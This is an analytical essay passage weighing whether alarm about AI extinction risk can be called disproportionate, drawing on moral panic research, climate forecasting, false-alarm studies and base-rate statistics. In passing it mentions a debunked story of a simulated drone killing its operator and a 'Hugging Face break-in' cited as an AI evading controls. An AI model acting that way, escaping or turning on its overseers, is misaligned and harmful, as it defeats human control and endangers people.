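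A consistent sceptic can accept that alarm cannot be called proportionate either. *Morální panika a její kritici* (Slačálek, 2018), a Czech survey of the debate, concludes that nobody can judge due proportion scientifically. A scholar who believes this can avoid calling alarm proportionate or disproportionate and study who is alarmed, when and why. That conclusion still leaves some room for judgments made by other means, since juries and doctors make defensible judgments of degree without a formula. Having to give up both labels does not refute the sceptic, but it does stop people from applying the scepticism to only one side.

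A different kind of case is a stronger challenge to the claim about the future. If a village feared an invasion of demons next spring and spent its harvest on fortifications, hardly anyone would hesitate to call the reaction excessive, even though the feared event lies in the future and there is no record of past invasions. People can judge the reaction without such a record because they know that demons do not exist. Ungar's defenders will say that this makes the case different, but the nonexistence of demons is a fact about the present that bears on what will happen next spring.

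### What is left when frequencies are missing

Climate change is a more serious example. No earlier industrial civilisation had doubled the carbon dioxide in its atmosphere, so scientists had no record of how often this ended badly, but they did have other evidence. Laboratory work in the 1850s had shown that carbon dioxide absorbs heat radiation. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated that doubling the gas would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius.

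The panel could do this because the prediction breaks into parts. Physicists can calculate how much heat the extra gas traps. Warmer air then holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Melting ice exposes darker ground and sea, which absorb more sunlight. Clouds may add to the warming or reduce it, and they were a large source of the uncertainty. Each of these processes already happens and scientists can observe it, even though the whole sequence had never run at that speed.

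The top of the panel's range was three times the bottom, which left a lot of uncertainty for a government planning sea walls, but the range still ruled out some predictions. Given the evidence available in 1979, it was wrong to say that doubling carbon dioxide would have no effect on temperature or that it would cause twenty degrees of warming. By 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had narrowed the likely range to between 2.5 and 4 degrees.

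The lack of frequencies removes one kind of evidence, but evidence about how the harm would occur remains, and sometimes that is enough to set limits.

Climate change is a favourable case, however. Researchers could test their understanding against ice ages and other past climates, which involved the same physics even though they were not instances of the feared event. Estimating the deaths or lost income that warming would cause also requires estimates of future harvests, migration and politics, which the physics does little to predict. A mechanism that nobody has tested piece by piece deserves even less trust. How well the mechanisms in arguments about AI have been tested is a separate question.

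The example also answers Beck's suggestion that a risk exists only in the public discussion of it. The statement "if carbon dioxide doubles, the planet will warm by at least a degree" describes properties that the gas and the planet have today. It would be true even if no newspaper had printed it, and even if people cut their emissions enough to prevent the doubling.

### Undefined, unknowable or known only roughly

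The claim that alarm about the future cannot be judged can mean that disproportion is undefined, that it is defined but unknowable, or that people can know it only within wide limits. These three claims need different evidence and have very different consequences for a critic of alarm about AI.

Alarm can be disproportionate to a danger only if the danger has a size for the alarm to exceed. Beck's account of risk suggests that future dangers have no such size, but the climate case is a good reason to reject this as a general truth about the future. A subtler version of the view survives for events like human extinction, where the only available probability is a credence. The evidence may not single out one correct figure, which would leave the exact amount of excess undefined, but some figures would still be better than others. One can also argue that fear and harm have no common unit, which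 was part of Waddington's complaint about the mugging study. But that difficulty applies equally to robberies already committed, so it doesn't distinguish future risks from past harms.

Anyone who calls disproportion unknowable accepts that the danger has a size but denies that anyone can find out about it. Cavanagh reports Ungar's view that claims about risk are "ultimately contradictory, ambiguous and incapable of resolution". Such claims do often contradict each other, but experts who disagree about a number may still agree that some numbers can be ruled out. Climate scientists, for example, argued about clouds for decades without reviving the idea that carbon dioxide has no effect. Garland grants that the extent of a social problem is never simply "revealed", but thinks that fairly solid evidence sometimes produces broad agreement. If the size of a danger were wholly unknowable, no observation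 should change our estimate of it. For AI, that would mean that neither a model's break-in at another company nor a decade without incidents should change the estimate.

The remaining claim, that we can judge whether concern is disproportionate only within wide limits, is the easiest to defend. Suppose the evidence about some future catastrophe is compatible with any probability from 0.1 to 20 percent. Someone who puts the probability at 90 percent is then overconfident, and someone who puts it at one in a million is complacent. But if one person puts it at 2 percent and another at 10 percent, neither can show that the other is panicking or complacent.

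A rough estimate is often enough to expose a gross exaggeration. Cohen imagines a country that receives about 200 false asylum claims a year while its newspapers say that bogus refugees are flooding in. The true number could be several times higher and the newspapers would still be exaggerating. The example concerns a present harm, but the same reasoning applies to a future one wherever evidence sets an upper limit.

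Estimates of public alarm are rough as well. According to Hier, Ungar complained in 2001 that researchers often have no direct evidence of what the public feels and use news coverage or new laws as a substitute. Journalists and legislators may be more or less alarmed than the public. A critic who treats a month of frightening headlines about AI as a measure of public fear could therefore misjudge the alarm even with a good estimate of the danger.

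People will also dispute where the limits lie. If the evidence about a danger were consistent with any probability from near zero to near certainty, knowing the risk "within limits" would be no better in practice than not knowing it, and Ungar would be right about that danger. The limits can also differ between claims within a single alarm. A prediction that AI will kill everyone by 2030 requires many things to happen in a few years, and evidence about the pace of those things can count against it. That evidence is much less useful for judging whether AI might kill everyone eventually.

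## The view that excess shows in how the alarm is spread

There is no record of AI catastrophes against which to measure alarm about AI, so some critics look at how people spread the alarm, which anyone can observe. They take invented stories and overheated language as signs that the alarm exceeds the danger.

### Goode's clues

Goode listed several such signs at the end of the 2008 article on LSD. False atrocity stories circulate. People describe the threat in extreme words like "holocaust" and "terrifying". They present unusual bad outcomes as typical, and reporters, citizens and legislators don't check whether terrible things are really happening. Politicians propose laws that would suspend ordinary constitutional guarantees, and activists connect their own causes to the campaign. Goode hedged, writing that such signs make a panic "possible" or "likely".

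The history of drug scares is a good reason to take the clues seriously. Around 1900, American news reports claimed that cocaine made Black men violent and almost immune to bullets, and in the early 1970s reporters claimed PCP users had the same immunity. Reporters also wrote of "instant addiction" to crack in the late 1980s and to methamphetamine a few years later. If a story stays the same while the drug changes, the drug's real effects are probably not its source, and a reader can notice the repetition without knowing any pharmacology.

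But Goode drew the clues from episodes already judged to be panics. To test how well they identify exaggeration, a researcher would also have to look for them in alarms about dangers that proved real. In 2020 false stories about Covid-19 spread widely and governments suspended ordinary freedoms of movement and assembly, yet the virus was a real danger that killed millions of people. Goode's list of inflated words also includes "unprecedented", but human extinction would literally be unprecedented.

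### The clues applied to AI

A false atrocity story has also spread about AI. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in Britain about a simulated drone tasked with destroying missile sites. He said the drone killed its human operator when told to hold fire and, after being retrained not to do that, destroyed the communications tower that relayed the orders. TWZ's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test* was among the reports that spread the story. Hamilton then admitted he had misspoken, and Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) gives the Air Force's explanation that he had described a thought experiment and that no such simulation had taken place. Hamilton added that nobody needed to run the experiment "to realise that this is a plausible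 outcome". Showing that the story was false did not settle whether a real system could behave that way.

*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) collects many more examples. Thierer defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology. Its signs resemble Goode's and include quasi-religious talk of godlike machines, constant references to *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping controls, and silence about the drawbacks of those controls. In June 2023 *Time* put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover. A *Guardian* editor reported that an article on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as one on best cases. Editors therefore have a reason to print frightening headlines whether or not the danger is large.

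The bandwagon clue fits as well. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Two researchers, Struckman and Kupiec, interviewed early signers and found that most did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter described. One signer, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". Counting signatures would therefore overestimate support for the extinction hypothesis.

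For the clue about legal guarantees, Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite a 2019 talk in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that preventing catastrophe might require mass surveillance, perhaps with a wearable "freedom tag". They also cite Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban. Both proposals come from writers, whereas Goode's clue concerns bills that politicians put forward. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues acknowledge that most theorists of extreme AI risk do not go as far as Bostrom.

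Other signs of excessive alarm are more useful for judging concern about drugs than concern about AI. In February 2023 *The New York Times* ran a front-page story about a columnist's conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, in which the chatbot tried to break up the columnist's marriage. One strange conversation is poor evidence of how chatbots usually behave. But someone who fears a single disastrous failure doesn't need to claim that failures are typical, just as an engineer investigating one collapsed bridge isn't claiming that most bridges fall down. Extreme language is also hard to judge when the claim is extreme. A neurologist who tells a patient that a tumour may be fatal can't say it much more mildly without leaving out the danger.

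### Panics that come back

If earlier generations reacted to radio much as people now react to AI, the reaction may have more to do with people than with AI. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) gives the fullest account of how such reactions recur. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of several hundred children were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas, and compared their habit to chronic alcoholism. Psychologists and doctors later raised nearly identical worries about comic books, television, video games and social media.

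Orben describes a cycle with four stages. First the public becomes worried about a new technology, usually because of its effects on children. Politicians then win credit for taking the worry seriously but leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they start again with the crude questions their predecessors asked about the previous technology. Their results arrive too late to guide policy, and by then attention has moved to a newer technology.

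This is good evidence that people would worry about a new technology even if it were harmless, but weaker evidence that the earlier worries were mistaken, because Orben finds that research did not settle them and people moved on. Orben also resists the conclusion that governments should wait for proof. By the time a technology's harms are plain, people may depend on it so heavily that controlling it is slow and expensive, so policymakers may have to act on incomplete evidence.

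Familiarity probably explains some of the fading. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* (2023) reports that personal experience with a technology makes people less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) suggests that some current concerns about AI may subside, as fears about early portable cameras did. But unfamiliarity doesn't seem to be the main source of the fear of extinction, since many of the people who build AI are among the most worried. This may be partly because people who already took the danger seriously chose to work on it.

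Tyler Austin Harper, who studies the history of Western fears about extinction, argues that fear of the end of the world recurs. *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* (Harper, 2024) compares the 2020s with the 1920s, when people shaken by a world war and a pandemic feared both new weapons and thinking machines. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, robots exterminate humanity. For Harper, such a mood becomes a panic when people are convinced that humanity is flawed beyond redemption and bound to destroy itself. This criticism of fatalism leaves open how likely disaster is, and Harper wants governments to treat AI and other existential risks as urgent priorities.

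One of Harper's examples shows how badly tone can mislead. Winston Churchill's 1924 essay "Shall We All Commit Suicide?" has most of the marks of a panic, including its title. In it, he asked whether a bomb the size of an orange might one day "blast a township at a stroke". The United States dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities 21 years later. Those bombs were much larger than an orange, and humanity has so far survived nuclear weapons, but a reader who dismissed the essay as hysterical would have missed a roughly correct forecast of a new kind of weapon.

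### An inverted panic

In Cohen's account, editors, clergy and politicians usually raise the alarm, and they direct it at a group with little power, the "folk devil". Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, argue that the AI panic reverses this pattern, because its main promoters are the chief executives, chief scientists and investors of the leading AI companies, who are warning about their own products. In their argument, the folk devil is now an imagined, superhumanly capable version of commercial software rather than a human group.

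Luccioni and LaCroix think the alarm serves these companies. Saying that a product could destroy civilisation implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which attracts investors. Licensing rules that follow from the alarm may also burden small competitors more than large firms. Luccioni and LaCroix apply Goode's clue about legal guarantees in reverse, arguing that while drug panics threaten citizens' protections, talk of unprecedented "rogue" agents helps companies escape ordinary duties. Their example is the Hugging Face break-in, which they regard as a corporate security failure at OpenAI that people came to discuss as a machine's unpredictable behaviour.

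The inversion is real but incomplete, because Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the Future of Life Institute do not run AI companies, and Weiss-Blatt and colleagues describe a large network of charities that promote the same fears. Calling the feared machine fictional also assumes too much. Scientists in 1979 could estimate what an atmosphere with twice the carbon dioxide would do, even though it did not exist. Luccioni and LaCroix's main thesis, that "AI" has no single referent, creates another difficulty for them. If the word covers both chatbots and programs that detect breast cancer, alarm about one system may be excessive while alarm about another is too weak, so there can be no single verdict on the "AI panic".

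### Do catastrophe headlines crowd out other worries?

Luccioni and LaCroix also object that fear of a future catastrophe diverts attention from harms AI already causes, such as pollution and the exploitation of workers. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of this claim at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 3,000 in each of the first two and 4,800 in the third. All were in the United States except 1,500 Britons in the second. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The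 New York Times*.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the effects of the catastrophe headlines. The adjusted *p* is the probability of an effect at least that large if the headlines did nothing, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

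| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
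| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If headlines about catastrophe crowded out other worries, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. Only one rating fell, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale in the second experiment, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Fabrizio Gilardi said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

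The experiments are strong evidence against a simple trade-off in readers' minds. But they didn't measure how legislators divide their time or how foundations divide their money, which is closer to what Luccioni and LaCroix have in mind, and reading a few headlines is much less exposure than years of coverage. Even proof of a trade-off would show that the alarm had a downside, not that it exceeded the danger.

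Participants considered existential harm less likely than immediate harm, but gave the two about the same score for impact. Extinction would plainly be worse than biased software, so a ten-point scale seems a poor way to measure how bad people think extinction would be.

Opinion polls have a similar weakness. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* found 73 percent of Americans concerned about a potential threat to human survival from AI, though they worried more about people using AI to hurt others. The figure doesn't show how likely respondents thought extinction was, because someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred and someone who thinks it almost certain can both truthfully report being concerned.

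Survey wording also affects the answers people give. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and finds that many people choose a middle answer when they can, as 37 percent did in a recent Pew Research Center survey. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. In Pew's, 52 percent were more concerned than excited and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports another poll in which eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control, which a person might want for reasons unrelated to extinction.

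The public is less united on how serious the risks are. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats call them very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans. The polls therefore show widespread concern, but they give weaker support for the consensus that Goode and Ben-Yehuda expected in a moral panic.

### Commercial interest and inside knowledge

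Some evidence supports the commercial explanation for the warnings. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes how AI firms build their pitch to investors around the imminent arrival of human-level AI. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, remarked that making people fear your work is a good way to make them think it is powerful. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues call this "AI Panic Marketing", and note that a newspaper profile of Anthropic's worried employees appeared on the day the company launched a new chatbot. They use "Panic-as-a-Business" for charities whose funding depends on the danger, and report that the foundation Open Philanthropy had put nearly half a billion dollars into training people to fight "rogue AI".

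Fear is a risky form of advertising, however, because frightened voters may demand laws that hurt the advertiser. Marketing also explains some warnings less well than others. Geoffrey Hinton left Google so he could speak about the danger, and the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" were asking for the means to slow the work they are paid to do. An executive who profits from a warning can also believe it. Insiders may know something the public doesn't, since they use new models first. But they learn more about what the models can do than about how governments and companies will respond, and people who already expect AI to be immensely powerful are more likely to take such jobs.

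A bad motive can cancel a warning's value as evidence of danger, but it does not make the warning evidence of safety. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is serious, and expects insiders to warn with 80 percent probability if it is and 20 percent if it is not. On hearing the warning, this person should raise the estimate to about 31 percent, because 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18) ≈ 0.31. If they then learn that insiders would warn with 80 percent probability either way, because warnings sell, the estimate should return to 10 percent but not fall below it.

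The same reasoning applies to most of Goode's clues. If people who are alarmed spread false stories and never check them, we should give their testimony little weight and look for better evidence, but that doesn't show that the danger is small.

One important exception is that reliance on invented stories may show that true cases are scarce, because people who have true stories have less need of false ones. How much this matters depends on whether true cases should exist by now, as they would have if the allegations in the satanic abuse scare had been true. We shouldn't expect past cases of human extinction, but if AI systems are prone to get around human controls, some should have been caught doing it. In 2023 a sceptic could fairly point out that the most famous example, the drone story, was made up. The Hugging Face break-in has since made that argument much weaker. The drone story is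 still false, but anyone who took that as proof that such behaviour was science fiction was mistaken.

### The same clues among those who dismiss the risk

People who dismiss the danger often show the same signs of excess. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) examines an editorial in the journal *Nature* that condemned "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk, and quotes critics in *The Washington Post* who thought the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". If quasi-religious language is a sign of panic, then Andreessen's title, *Why AI Will Save the World*, should count too. President Trump's use of the word "HOAX" is also hardly less heated than a magazine cover about the end of humanity.

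Weiss-Blatt and colleagues illustrate the dangers of making policy from fear with the internment of Japanese people in the United States during the Second World War. Their comparison is itself heated, although they complain of overheated rhetoric. It also works against inferring from people's conduct that a danger is exaggerated, because the United States was fighting a real war with Japan when it committed this grave injustice.

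Motives can be questioned on this side too. Andreessen invests in technology companies, and Thierer and Barkley work for think tanks that favour light regulation. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, an open letter in a newsletter from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, accuses an "anti-AI coalition" of surveying the public to find messages that will turn people against AI. Its author respects sincere fear of extinction but disagrees with it. However, campaigns routinely test their messages, and a message that tests well may still be true.

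Some of the anger on both sides comes from social media. *Social media and moral panics* (2020) concludes that these platforms make agitated speech more prominent, so a person who follows the AI debate online will see angrier posts from each camp than are typical of it.

A critic who treats heated language as proof that alarmed people overstate the danger must also treat it as proof that dismissive people who use it understate the danger. Both groups could be wrong in these ways. But Yudkowsky has put humanity's chance of survival at about zero and Andreessen thinks there is almost nothing to fear, so learning that the truth lies between their views would rule out very little.

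## Judging by frequencies: past false alarms and base rates

One way to narrow the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Andreessen is to apply the frequency standard and look at how often earlier fears proved right. Statisticians call this a base rate.

In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls AI "the latest in a series of panics" and says that all the others proved wrong. In 1964 the *New Republic* announced an age of famine, but an age of obesity followed. In the early 1970s writers thought that the earth could not sustain four billion people, but it now has eight billion.

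The famine forecast is his best example, because it rested on a respectable argument. Population was growing quickly, with no matching growth in farmland. Plant breeders then produced wheat and rice that yielded far more grain per field, which few forecasters had allowed for. An argument for disaster includes only the steps its author thought of, whereas past outcomes also reflect inventions, repairs and changes of habit that nobody foresaw. Someone who knew only that such forecasts had been failing since Thomas Malthus's day could have made a better prediction than someone who studied the argument closely.

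Base rates also guard against special pleading, since anyone with a new fear can explain why this case is different. *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) describes AI's risks as often "more evolutionary than revolutionary", which would make experience with earlier technologies a fair guide. *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023) goes further, calling the fear of generative AI a familiar "tech panic" and asking lawmakers to hold off on new rules until the panic passes.

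Lewis's list is weaker evidence than it looks. He includes a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, and answers that Covid-19 killed seven million. Governments reported roughly that many deaths, but the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in the first two years alone, so the pundit was much closer than Lewis allows. Lewis also makes an exception for nuclear weapons, which he considers the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe. A list of failed alarms also cannot give a frequency, because it leaves out the warnings that came true, such as those about asbestos and thalidomide.

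### Disasters and warnings have different frequencies

"Few technologies cause disasters" and "few warnings of disaster come true" sound like the same claim, but either can be true without the other.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 new technologies, or 1 percent, cause serious harm, and people raise the alarm about 8 of those 10 and 12 of the 990 harmless ones. Then 8 of the 20 warnings, or 40 percent, are correct. If people instead raised the alarm about 400 of the harmless ones, only 8 of 408 warnings, or about 2 percent, would be correct. The disaster rate is the same in both cases, but people are less selective about raising the alarm in the second. A critic who cites the rarity of disasters has therefore not shown that people are unselective.

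The sociologist Allan Mazur tried to measure the second frequency directly. He took 31 public controversies over the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971, which the researcher Edward Lawless had already collected. Mazur chose old cases so that science would have had time to settle them. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. The sample is so small that even if it were a random draw, the true share of valid warnings could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 75 percent.

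Mazur also looked for early signs that separated true warnings from false ones. Warnings that began as ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution turned out to be true more often than those from government officials or campaigners. Warnings that appeared in isolation were also true more often than those that came amid other health scares. Heavily publicised warnings were as likely to be true as the rest, which is direct evidence against treating publicity as a sign that a warning is wrong, as some critics of AI alarm do. The pattern for sources had exceptions. For example, Mazur counted Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* attacked the pesticide DDT, as a citizen and journalist.

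### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In 2001, the European Environment Agency published a volume about early warnings that governments had ignored. Its editors also asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but received none they thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner looked for such cases for *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, their chapter in the agency's 2013 sequel. They searched the literature for terms like "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and assembled 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from a handful of books, several by critics of regulation.

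They counted a case as false only if it met two conditions. A government must have acted against the suspected risk, and later evidence must have supported at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose it. They took that phrase from a scale on which high confidence begins at 67 percent. For the evidence they relied first on international scientific panels, then on national ones, and then on journal articles. Their table of cases gives these totals:

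| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered too few of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were food irradiation, a maize disease called Southern corn leaf blight, and the swine flu of 1976. Anyone who compiles a list of failed panics may include real risks by mistake, as critics did with acid rain, damage to the ozone layer and global warming.

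Four out of 88 is less than 5 percent, but that figure depends heavily on how a false alarm is defined. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism may be the best-known false health alarm of recent decades, yet it does not count because no government restricted the vaccine. Requiring a government restriction makes sense in a study of over-regulation but not in a study of alarm, since frightened parents refused the vaccine anyway. The share also depends on which cases are included in the total. Among the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner judged either real or false, 4 were false, or 12.5 percent. If we add the 11 unregulated alarms as false, the share is 15 out of 43, or 35 percent. (This is somewhat too high, because one of the 11 concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.) If the 32 unsettled cases also turned out to be false, the share would be 47 out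 of 75, or 63 percent.

In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) criticised an earlier version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox liked the idea of counting false alarms but thought that the criteria labelled highly uncertain risks as "real". He objected, for instance, to treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as causes. On such criteria even a nonexistent risk could count as real, which would explain why the study found so few false alarms. The 2013 table gives this complaint some support, since it lists the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate as a real risk, though food regulators generally consider it safe.

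Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and Mazur did. He counted the American cranberry scare of 1959, over traces of a weedkiller that might cause cancer, as a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner list it as undecided. His share of false alarms, 13 out of 31 or 42 percent, is many times theirs, and much of the gap probably comes from how they classified cases like this.

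They go too far in concluding that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored dangers. Their 88 cases are a sample of alleged false alarms, with no count of ignored dangers for comparison. The agency's examples of ignored dangers came from volumes of chosen case studies. The two counts show only that warnings about technology and health have come true often enough that nobody can dismiss a new one merely because it is a warning. But nearly all of these cases concern drugs, foods, chemicals and diseases, whose effects scientists could look for in people or animals. Neither study measures how often warnings of human extinction are right.

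### What ten quiet years can rule out

For extinction itself the count is zero, and statisticians have methods for drawing conclusions from a count of zero. Suppose some catastrophe has the same chance *p* of happening every year, and each year is independent of the others. The chance of ten years without it is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. If we look for the value of *p* that would make ten quiet years only 5 percent likely, we get

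(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

The 95 percent upper bound is therefore about 26 percent a year. If the true annual chance were higher, a decade without an event would happen less than one time in twenty. Even a harmless activity with a ten-year record would have the same bound, so the bound is not an estimate of the risk.

The "rule of three" is a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of trials. Here it gives 30 percent, which is a little high, but it is close to the exact answer once there are more than about 30 trials. Drug researchers use it constantly. If none of 300 patients has a side effect, up to 1 percent of future patients could still have it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding from zero events that a drug is harmless, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.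 *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule may also overestimate the frequency of a side effect nobody has seen.

Bounds of this kind shrink slowly. The public has used chatbots like ChatGPT for about four years, and four quiet years give an upper bound of 53 percent a year. Getting the bound below 1 percent a year would take about 300 quiet years. Counting days instead of years makes no difference, because the daily bound is smaller but each year has 365 days in which something could go wrong.

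A quiet decade is only weak evidence against the estimates people actually give. Evan Hubinger puts the odds of extinction within ten years above 10 percent. A 10 percent risk over ten years is a little over 1 percent a year, and the most likely result is still that humanity survives the decade. Someone evenly split between a 10 percent risk and no risk at all should, after ten quiet years, lower their credence in the 10 percent figure from 50 percent to 47 percent.

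People who want an estimate instead of a bound sometimes use the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule puts the chance that it happens next time at

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Laplace assumed at the start that every value of *p* from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. Each year without a catastrophe makes the high values less likely, and the formula gives the average of *p*, weighted by these updated probabilities. The result equals the frequency we would have observed with two extra years, one with a catastrophe and one without. After ten years without a catastrophe, the chance of one in the eleventh is 1/12, or about 8 percent.

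The same reasoning puts the chance of at least one catastrophe in the following ten years at 10/21, or 48 percent. Nobody should believe that about an arbitrary danger, since the calculation would give the same result for an invasion from Mars. The problem is the starting assumption of a 50 percent chance of catastrophe in the first year. With so little data, the answer depends almost entirely on that assumption. Someone who starts with a chance of 1 in 1,000, and holds that view as firmly as if it rested on 1,000 years of observation, ends up at 1 in 1,010 after ten quiet years.

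### A hazard that grows

Both rules also assume a constant hazard, meaning that *p* is the same every year. This is reasonable for asteroid impacts, because their rate changes little from one century to the next. It is a poor assumption for a technology that becomes more capable each year, if the feared harm depends on its capability.

Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe starts at 1 in 10,000 and doubles every year. By the tenth year it is about 5 percent. The chance of getting through all ten years safely is 90 percent, so we should expect a quiet decade. But the yearly chance then rises to 10 percent in the eleventh year, 20 percent in the twelfth and 41 percent in the thirteenth, which leaves a 42 percent chance of surviving those three years. Laplace's rule, applied at the end of the quiet decade, would give 79 percent.

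The numbers are invented, and hazards can also shrink. Flying became much safer over the twentieth century, even as aircraft became faster and larger, because engineers studied each crash and fixed what had caused it. Someone who thinks AI will follow the same course expects *p* to fall, while someone who thinks more capable systems will be harder to control expects it to rise. Ten quiet years don't show which of them is right. Similarly, if researchers test a drug at a tenth of the intended dose and find no side effects, they have evidence that the small dose is safe, but what this implies about the full dose depends on how the drug works.

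So a sceptic can conclude from the record only that the systems people have used so far were not extremely dangerous. Few alarmed people deny this. They mainly fear systems that nobody has built yet.

### Which past cases resemble AI?

A longer record would help, and the obvious way to get one is to include other things that resemble AI. But AI resembles many things, and the answer depends largely on the reference class, the set of past cases chosen for comparison.

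Philosophers call this the reference class problem. An insurer who wants to estimate the chance that a particular woman of fifty will live to eighty can look up women of fifty, smokers of fifty or marathon runners of fifty. If she is all three, each class gives a different frequency, and the class of people exactly like her contains only her, so it has no past cases. Alan Hájek, in "The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too" (2007), argued that even people who define probability as a degree of belief, rather than as frequency, face this problem. They can escape it by allowing any consistent set of beliefs, but then they cannot explain why probabilities should guide decisions. If they require beliefs to fit the evidence, they have to say which similarities count as evidence, and the problem returns. Hájek proposed that probabilities are always relative to a class or condition, so the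 woman has one chance as a smoker and another as a runner, but he conceded that this does not tell the insurer which to use.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) offers a partial solution for people who make many predictions at once, as insurers do. They can check their predictions against outcomes in many overlapping groups and correct the errors. The method does not settle any single case, such as human extinction.

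The starting probability for AI depends heavily on the choice of reference class. The counts in the table are round figures for illustration, and the last column applies Laplace's rule to them.

| Reference class | Outcome counted | Illustrative record | Chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions of doomsday | Humanity ends | 0 of 200 | 0.5% |
| General-purpose technologies | Humanity ends | 0 of 24 | 4% |
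| Encounters between groups of unequal power | The weaker group loses control of its future | 15 of 20 | 73% |

Sceptics such as Lewis prefer to judge AI risk by the long record of doomsday predictions, all of which have failed. But those predictions have little in common except their conclusion. Many came from readings of scripture, so their failure is weak evidence about a forecast that computer scientists make on other grounds. Some alarms listed as failures, such as the millennium bug, also prompted a response that may have averted the harm.

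General-purpose technologies are those that spread through the whole economy, such as steam power and electricity. Economists have listed about two dozen since the domestication of plants. This is the natural class for anyone who agrees with O'Shaughnessy that AI's risks are evolutionary. None of these technologies ended humanity, but a record of 24 cases is still compatible with a chance of up to about 12 percent per technology, by the same calculation as for the quiet years. The choice of outcome matters as much as the choice of class, because several of these technologies helped armies kill millions of people.

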